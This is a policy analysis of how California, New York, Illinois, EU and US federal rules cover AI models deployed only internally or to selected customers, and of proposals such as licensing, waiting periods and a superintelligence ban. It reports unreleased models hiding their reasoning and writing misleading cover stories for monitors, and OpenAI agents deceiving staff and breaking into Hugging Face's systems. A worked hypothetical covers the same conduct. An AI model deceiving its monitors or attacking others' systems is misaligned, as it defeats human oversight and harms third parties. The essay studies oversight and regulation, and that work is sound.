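In late November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models that had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. According to Mills, they said the most advanced of these models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One of the main ways to supervise agents is to read their written reasoning for signs that they are planning something they shouldn't do. If the claim is true, this method is becoming less reliable.

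Some sources believe researchers can fix the problem, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

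This is stronger evidence than most anonymous reports because it has so many sources, many of whom presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But it is weak evidence about how dangerous any particular model is, because the sources are unnamed and the report gives no test results that another researcher could check. The people most worried about a technology may also be the most likely to talk to a journalist.

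Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to hear a worried employee's concerns because they work in the same building and can examine the model. At OpenAI, however, Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. An employee who fears the company's reaction may prefer to go to a journalist, who can publish the warning but has no access to the model and no way to verify it.

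## What do laws and government agreements now require of systems that are not public?

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has forbidden AI companies to punish certain employees for taking evidence about private models to the state's attorney general. An employee is protected if her job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents and she has good reason to believe that the company's work poses a substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

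SB 53 also places duties on companies for models they use only internally. New York and Illinois have copied much of it, and the European Union's AI Act may cover some of the same models. The American federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

### Four laws compared

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, becoming the first state to require developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

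All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Training with that many operations would take about 12 days on a hundred thousand chips that each perform a million billion operations a second. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

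The American columns below are based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
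|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 for filing, 2028 for frameworks and audits | 2 August 2025 |
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, mostly large ones | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or run at least partly in New York | Much the same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
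| Does it reach restricted deployment? | Yes, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with a similar exception | Yes |
| Does it reach internal deployment? | Yes, through separate duties | Yes, through separate duties | Yes, through separate duties | Probably, in some cases |
| What must a large developer do, and when? | Publish a safety framework; summarise internal risks every three months; report critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but report within 72 hours; file a statement before developing or running a model | New York's duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Assess risks throughout a model's life; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
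| Who sees the result? | The public sees the framework, and officials see the rest | The same | The same, but the public also sees a redacted audit | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties are small for a leading developer, but the EU's fines could be a significant expense. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation.

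The state laws do more through the safety framework. A large developer is legally bound to follow whatever framework it publishes. It can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can enforce only the framework published under the law, so if a company's real safety policy is in a different document, the state can't enforce that policy. This makes thezvi's complaint about Anthropic more serious.

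The revenue threshold creates an odd exception for companies that keep everything private. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model, use it only for research and sell nothing. Unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue, it wouldn't need a framework or have to send the state summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents, but none of the three state laws sets a penalty for a small developer that doesn't report them.

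The threshold for computing power could also become outdated quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then next year a developer could match a model that needs 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today and stay below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

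### Selected customers

The three states define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes restricted deployment, so a company that offers a new frontier model to ten approved security firms must publish a transparency report by the day it does so, as it would for a public release. In its report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

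The reporting duty is less clear when the ten firms get an existing model with fewer refusals. The company owes a new report only if it has substantially modified the model, and it describes in its own framework how it decides whether it has. It could argue that the report on the ordinary version already covers the looser one, even though the looser one is more dangerous if misused.

A model also isn't "deployed" if the company shares it mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. This sensibly exempts sharing with testers such as METR. But a bank that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in its own software, and tells the developer how well it worked, is both a customer and a tester, so it is unclear whether the exemption applies. The laws also don't define "third party", so it is uncertain whether sharing a model with a sister company counts as deploying it.

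Government uses get the broadest exemptions. All three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that supplies an army may therefore have to tell the public less about the arrangement than one that supplies a bank, although an army can do far more harm.

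### Models that never reach a market

Product laws usually apply when a company puts something on the market. This works reasonably well for products like kettles, which can hurt very few people before they are sold. But an AI model can do harm before release, and if the company never sells it, a law of this kind never applies.

The American transparency report has this weakness. A company that uses its own model isn't making it available to a third party, so these three laws leave little room for the broader reading of "deploy" that Stix and colleagues found possible elsewhere. They deal with internal use through separate duties for large developers:

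- The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.
- The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company.
- The company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

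The last duty is limited because it applies to "any assessment". A company that makes few assessments has little to summarise, unless its framework commits it to making more. In California the developer can also set a different schedule, as long as it is reasonable and the developer notifies the state in writing. In New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's name, owners and contacts but does not describe its models. Although the requirement resembles a licence, neither law provides for rejecting a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of the company's share of the regulator's costs.

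The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, which seems to exempt private models. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that guide how courts read the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in serious internal use would be covered, because companies connect them to tools and internal data. They don't think a company could claim the Act's scientific research exemption when it uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models.

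They may be too confident, because the same recital says the duties shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An AI company could argue that this covers its research agents, and a regulator could reply that those agents build what the company sells. The Act also applies only if there is some connection with the EU, which may be missing if a company uses a private model only in San Francisco. The case for applying the Act is much stronger if engineers in the company's Dublin office use the model too.

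### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper find three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight even where a law is meant to cover them.

The first is uncertain scope, because California, New York and the Illinois bill all leave "extensively" undefined. Presumably a year of work by 30,000 agents is extensive use and a week's trial by five engineers isn't, but a company has to decide for itself about anything in between, and it has an interest in calling its work a trial.

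A second gap is that internal systems keep changing between assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. If each day's changes made it 1% better at some dangerous task, it would be about a third better after four weeks. But the company decides which changes are important enough to report, and no single one would look that way. The EU's code of practice ties new assessments to changes in a model's abilities or tools rather than to a fixed schedule. This is a better rule for a system that changes daily, but it also relies on the company to notice and admit that a change was significant.

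Regulators still have limited information about systems that are not public. California receives summaries of a company's risk assessments without the test results behind them, so officials cannot independently check a conclusion that the risk is low. New York's register will list the companies its regulator can contact, but not their private models. The EU's code requires a detailed report on a model only when a company places it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mostly see a high-level description of the company's safety process.

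Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, and it partly closes this last gap. From 2028 a large developer must give an independent auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The rule on financial interests might have made it harder for Anthropic to choose Accenture, with which it ran a joint business group, although such a partnership may not count as a financial interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

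The auditor checks whether a company has obeyed the law, not whether its model is safe. A company could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

Employees can fill some of the gaps in between. California's SB 53 and the Illinois bill both require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going further than California here. In California, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Illinois bill has no such provision, and New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers.

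### What counts as an incident?

The state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. It covers four things:

- theft of a model's trained parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
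- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 would probably not require a developer to report that a foreign government stole an unreleased model if nobody died or was injured. The EU's code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it.

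July's attack on Hugging Face would also be a borderline case. It injured nobody and seems to have done far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether its agents had deceived the company and how dangerous that deception was. The exception for tests might not apply, because the attack happened during a test of hacking rather than deception.

Even if the attack did count, the reporting deadline would have fallen after Hugging Face told the public. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August, 19 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. Under both laws, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time, because the limit runs only from when the company knows enough about the incident. Only an imminent risk of death or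 serious injury shortens the limit to 24 hours.

General law can apply to cases outside these definitions. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company is a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

### Two voluntary federal arrangements

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It sets up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. It prohibits mandatory licensing or approval of models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

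Law firms differ on which release the 30 days precede. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says the government gets the model before the developer's "other trusted partners" do, which would put the review before restricted deployment as well as public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the government gets it before broader release, and advises developers to consider whether their product timelines should allow for the review. On either reading, a company that never releases its model has no reason to submit it.

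The government classifies the tests it uses to choose which models to examine. This is reasonable, because a public list of dangerous abilities and how to measure them could help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company has skipped a review it should have had, or whether the threshold for review is sensible.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary process, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. ITPro reported an American push for testing a month before release, which suggests that something like this process is in use. Skadden thinks the process could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Nothing yet requires developers to take part or to act on what the government finds.

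Latham & Watkins add that the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those crimes usually require intent, so this priority fits a criminal who uses AI much better than a company whose agents escape by accident.

The White House Accord of 29 September sets out four layers of controls, including internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board, according to the Associated Press. Unlike a review before release, controls on a company can in principle cover the models it keeps private. The accord may therefore be more useful than the June order for internal deployment, but no agency can fine a signatory that ignores it. A company that lied to investors about its compliance might still face a lawsuit under ordinary law.

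VandeHei and Allen noted that no new law had followed by early December. OpenAI signed the accord but complains that it does not know its rivals' safety standards. If the accord had worked well, OpenAI would also have learned more about them.

### A private model and an incident in its third month

Imagine a company in San Francisco with offices in New York and Chicago. It earns billions from older models, so it is a large developer. It trains a new frontier model and uses it extensively for six months without giving anyone else access. In the third month, agents running on the model deceive the staff who monitor them and break into another organisation's computers. Nobody gets hurt, and the company finds out the same day. Assume the deception is serious enough to make this a critical safety incident.

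The company's duties depend heavily on when it starts using the model:

| | Use begins on 1 July 2026 | Use begins on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Complete the review in its California framework | The same, follow a New York framework, and file statements in New York and Illinois |
| Incident in the third month | Discovered on 10 September; report to California by 25 September | Discovered on 10 March; report to New York, and probably Illinois, by 13 March, and to California by 25 March |
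| Every three months | Send California summaries of any internal risk assessments, around the end of September and December | Send them to California, New York and probably Illinois, around the end of March and June |
| Public report on the model | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None before 2028 |

The Illinois start date for incident reports and summaries is only probable, because the engrossed bill doesn't set a separate date for them. Illinois laws without a start date usually take effect at the beginning of the following year.

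In the 2026 version, the public might learn very little. The incident report is exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual report on such incidents, but the report will contain only anonymous, combined information. The victim might be the first to tell the public, as Hugging Face was in July.

If the agents had broken in without deceiving anyone, the company wouldn't have to report the attack to any of the three states. Officials might then learn of it from the next summary, but only if the company had assessed the resulting risk and chosen to mention the attack.

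The EU's AI Act might add a duty to report a serious incident if the company also used the model in Europe, though that depends on how the argument about purely internal processes is resolved. The company would have nothing to do under the June order during the six months, since it plans no release. If it had signed the accord, its auditor and board committee might investigate the incident, but no law would require them to do so or to publish their findings.

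None of the three state laws lets an official order the company to stop using the model for the remaining three months. A state could go to court under general law, as California has against OpenAI, but only if it knew about the incident. The company would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model in the seventh month. That report would have to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, but the laws don't explicitly require it to describe the incident.

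### Where "unregulated" is accurate

California regulates large developers' frontier models even when nobody outside the company can use them. The company must publish and follow a framework and report internal risks to the state. These rules mostly require disclosure, and no official has to approve or test a model. Small developers are close to unregulated, because the law sets no penalty for breaking the few rules that apply to them.

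The private use of models in New York remains unregulated until the end of December 2026. It is also largely unregulated in Illinois, where the requirement to publish and follow a framework starts a year later. The EU regulates both public and restricted deployment, with fines large enough to matter. It is not yet clear whether EU rules also cover a model that only its maker uses.

In the rest of the United States, no binding federal rule written for these risks applies, but state laws can cover developers in other states. Crowell & Moring says the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes every major developer. California's duties apply to the developer rather than to individual models, so a Texas company that sells one model to Californians probably also has to report on the private models it runs in Texas. New York's law applies only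 to models with some connection to the state, so it would not cover a model built and used entirely in Texas.

Location matters less for the risk of concentrated power, because none of the three state laws is written to address that risk. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that AI commits without meaningful human oversight. If a chief executive closely directed his company's private AI to break into a rival's computers, hacking laws would apply, but the attack might fall outside the frontier AI laws because a human was directing the AI. If he used the AI lawfully to overtake every competitor and make the government depend on him, the frontier AI laws might not require him to report anything.

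## Which rules could check restricted and internal deployment?

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI lets an official stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it in-house. Congress could change that after January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI. The White House may well oppose such a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

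The most detailed proposal comes from Amodei, whose essay of 30 November 2026 sets out five principles for a federal law. They would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also make serious incidents public.
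2. Government agencies, or private testers whom the government licenses, test and audit the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
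5. Safety standards rise with capability, and the authorities can block the training or use of a model that doesn't meet the standard for its level.

Congress could also pass something much weaker, such as a duty to disclose, or much stricter, such as a ban.

### Disclosure about private models

The lightest rule would require companies to describe the models they use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, divides the useful information into four categories. The examples below show what each could reveal.

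| Category | What a company might disclose | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results in hacking, biology and AI research | The private model is far ahead of anything others could use to defend themselves |
| Usage | How many agents run, on what work and with what permissions | Agents can alter the software that monitors them |
| Safety mitigations | What the monitors look for and how often they raise an alarm | Alarms have tripled but the staff who answer them have not |
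| Governance | Who can approve looser refusals, and who can overrule that person | One executive has an unrestricted version that nobody else may use |

The last category matters most for the concentration of power, since a model can pass every safety test and still serve one person.

Some of this information would help thieves or competitors, so the researchers also consider ways to reduce the risks of disclosing it, such as publishing part of it and sending the rest to a regulator in confidence. Amodei's plan, as summarized in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), would similarly have companies announce serious incidents publicly but let them share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators.

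Disclosure fails if companies write reports that are accurate but uninformative. A company could truthfully report that people review every important change its agents make, even if those people approve each change within seconds. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Disclosure alone also doesn't stop a company from doing what it discloses. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) described transparency laws as one of several measures that were not enough but had felt like all that was possible.

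### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know that a company's report is misleading. California and Illinois already protect some staff who report wrongdoing, and a federal law could protect every employee and contractor in the country and void any contract that forbids them to talk to a regulator. Protecting whistleblowers costs less than any other way to learn about something a company is hiding, such as an instruction to give a model a secret loyalty.

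Whistleblowing works only if enough people know what is going on. If 200 people know about a serious breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know, that chance falls to about 10%. The protection therefore weakens as a company automates its research, which is when outsiders most need it.

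A reward might persuade more people to speak up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield at most $300,000 each. An early employee of a company worth over a trillion dollars might risk losing shares worth far more than that, so rewards would be more useful if penalties were larger.

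Employees can also be wrong, or know only part of the story, so somebody still has to check what they report.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

Under Amodei's plan, auditors would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. They would also try to breach the security protecting a model's trained parameters and the company's secret methods. These tests could reveal that a company had exaggerated its safeguards, even if it sincerely believed its own claims.

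An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to go easy on it. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, instead of letting each factory choose and pay its own. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory's pollution was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Lawmakers could copy this for AI by having the regulator choose the auditor and set the fee, whereas Illinois will let the developer pay.

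Even an honest audit examines a model only on particular days, while the company may change it every week. Embedded evaluators are also present between audits. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, Amodei proposed in September that these evaluators be free to publish their main findings and report what access they were given, without editing by the company.

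Anthropic and OpenAI have each negotiated their own terms with evaluators. A law could set the terms that companies are tempted to narrow, for example by giving evaluators the right to talk to any employee in private.

Placing evaluators inside a company isn't enough on its own. American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks for years before the 2008 financial crisis and still failed to prevent it. People who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its risks as the staff do. The Hot Air column claims that Anthropic and its associates control the institutions that would do the evaluating. It cites funding and personal ties, but no case in which an evaluator changed a finding to please the company. Still, few people are qualified for this work, and many of them know each other. A regulator could rotate evaluators between companies and bar them from taking a job at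 one for a year or two afterwards.

### Permission to train or use a model

Disclosure, audits and evaluators all leave the final decision with the company. Licensing gives it to somebody else. In July 2026 the heads of the three leading companies had all published plans that moved some way towards this. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on a good deal:

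- Independent outsiders should test frontier models before release.
- A single body should set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models that are too dangerous.
- The United States should lead.
- The rules should apply only to the small class of most powerful models.

They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release. Sacks thought Hassabis's proposed watchdog sounded more like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, but he also thought it was a government agency in disguise. In September, Altman welcomed a federal framework but thought companies should act without waiting for one. He said government support was most clearly needed for international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's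 *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

The July plans concentrated on tests before release, which would miss a model that never goes on sale. Amodei's November plan closes that gap by letting the authorities block training and internal use as well. Altman has also moved towards earlier checks, telling the United Nations Security Council that developers shouldn't train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. OpenAI already writes such "safety cases" before its most important reinforcement learning runs. Under licensing, an outsider would decide whether the case was good enough.

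The main safeguard in Amodei's plan is that the authorities could block a model only through clearly defined procedures. To be effective, these would have to include published criteria, a deadline for each decision, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. Otherwise an official could delay a model indefinitely without formally refusing it.

The agency would often make mistakes even with good procedures. Suppose one in 20 new frontier models is too dangerous to use, and the agency's tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the agency would block four dangerous ones and nine or ten safe ones, and approve one dangerous one. The share of dangerous models among those in use would fall from 5% to about 1%. But about seven in ten blocks would be mistakes, so companies would need a quick way to appeal, or to fix a problem and have the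 model retested.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that the tests could be anywhere near this good. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. A licence could then become "safety-washing", giving official approval to companies that carry on dangerously. If the tests caught only 20% of dangerous models, the agency would approve four out of every five of them.

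A company might also use its licence as an excuse after an accident, so Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every rule. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas.

Sacks expects licensing to create a queue. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and points out that regulators take years to approve new medicines and aircraft (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). The length of the queue would depend on the number of models. Analysts expect the number above California's threshold to rise from about 30 in 2027 to over 200 in 2030, or about 57 a year. An agency with five teams that each reviewed one model a month could review 60 a year and just keep up. If every model came in three versions that all needed review, the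 backlog would grow by about 110 a year. An agency could avoid this by reviewing only substantial changes and raising the threshold as ordinary models became more powerful, but Congress would have to give it the staff and freedom to do so.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it helps design its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, so it would do some good even if Westover and Sheffield are right about the tests.

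An extreme example shows how much good a waiting period could do. Suppose a new model takes 120 days of research with today's AI, and each new model doubles the speed of research. With no wait, the next models take 60, 30, 15 days and so on, so in theory a company could produce any number of them within 240 days. In practice, it would run out of chips long before that. If each new model has to wait before the company can use it for research, the company keeps working with the newest model whose wait is over.

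| Rule | New models in the first year |
|---|---|
| No wait | No limit after eight months |
| 14-day wait | No practical limit by the end of the year |
| 60-day wait | 7 |
| 90-day wait | 5 |
| For comparison, no speed-up from AI at all | 3 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would only postpone a runaway. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would prevent one in the first year, but research would still go about twice as fast as it would without AI, and the pace would keep rising afterwards. The example supports Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, who told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

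The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the initial number of days. A stricter version would also bar a company from finishing another frontier model during the previous model's waiting period. With a 60-day wait, this would limit each company to about six frontier models a year, however fast its AI became.

Companies could also get around a waiting period. The rule applies to models that are much more capable than their predecessors, so a company could release ten versions that were each 3% better and end up 34% ahead without triggering it. Or it could describe its work as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its own trial. An evaluator inside the company would be much more likely to notice either tactic than an official who read a report every three months.

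### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its developers intended, if it is vastly beyond their understanding. They want the industry to limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may surpass humans. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

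The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. It is more specific about measurement. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text consists of *N* pieces, and the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

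perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

A model that always gave the right piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. A better model has a lower number.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparing companies on this measure is difficult, partly because models divide text into different pieces. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1 in 100, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, although both models gave the whole word the same probability. A regulator could solve this by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per piece and testing every model on the same secret text. Pachocki's other concern, that perplexity misses improvements from letting a model reason step by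 step, is harder to fix. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

Perplexity also has no obvious level that corresponds to human ability. People are already worse than AI at predicting the next piece of a text, so we can't tell from perplexity alone when a model has gone too far beyond them.

OpenAI's suggestion for the first threshold is more promising. It would require companies to show that they can still monitor the model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest why this is worth checking separately from behaviour. On one safety test, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 18.8% of cases and Astra in only 3.4%, so a regulator who looked only at behaviour would have seen an improvement. But according to Tom's Hardware, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

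### A ban on AI that people can't control

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think limits and waiting periods are too weak. Common Dreams reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations were in place.

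The case for a ban rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build such a system safely. According to Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, researchers have no method, even in theory, for making a very capable AI reliably care about what people want. Even if somebody built a perfectly obedient one, every rival government would see it as a threat and have a reason to steal or destroy it. The essay concludes that no existing institution could be trusted to hold one without provoking an attack.

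Amodei thinks careful work can make AI controllable, and he fears authoritarian states would keep developing it while the United States paused. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. An answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause is about China and how much about the benefits of AI.

A ban would cover private models as easily as public ones, since it would apply to development. But the law would have to define "surpassing human intellect". A calculator surpasses people at arithmetic, and OpenAI's unreleased model can write hundreds of mathematics papers. A ban might come too late if it applied only to AI that outperformed everyone at every task, but it would cover many useful tools if outperforming people at a single task were enough. The law would need thresholds much like OpenAI's, with the same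 measurement problems.

The temporary pause would end only when Congress passed comprehensive rules, so a deadlock could prolong it for years. Companies would also keep the models they had already trained. Unless the law restricted how they used those models, the company with the best private model when the pause began would keep its advantage, because nobody could legally train a better one.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

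Sacks thinks Amodei's rules would benefit Anthropic. He describes testing and evaluation as fixed costs that large companies can absorb, especially when their product is a single family of models. He says they would not work for the many small custom models that other businesses build (VandeHei and Allen). If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.06% of its annualised revenue, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend all of it.

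Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute is also suspicious, though he told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine. He thinks commercial interests matter a great deal too, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper competitors catch up. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, also thinks the safety concerns are partly sincere, but she calls the timing of the appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious", since they came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American ones on price.

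Companies have raised false alarms before, which is another reason for doubt. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared fake news and spam. The model looks primitive today. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) concludes that politicians should demand evidence before they act on the next warning. That is fair, and it supports independent testing, because companies can also underestimate danger, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

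Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes Amodei for saying a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam argues that rules that apply only to companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Size thresholds would address much of what Sacks says about cost. Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare the start-up and the small custom models. OpenAI's leaders took the same position in 2023, warning against applying similar standards to technology far below the level that worried them (The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). A new company competing at the frontier would eventually have to comply. If it were spending $1 billion a year on computing, $50 million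 in compliance costs would add 5%, a burden but probably not enough to keep it out.

Spending on computing would be a better threshold than revenue, because the state laws' revenue thresholds exempt well-funded start-ups with nothing on sale. A high threshold would also exempt small open-weight models, which worry safety advocates. Congress would have to accept some of the risk from those models, or lower the threshold and give up part of the answer to Sacks.

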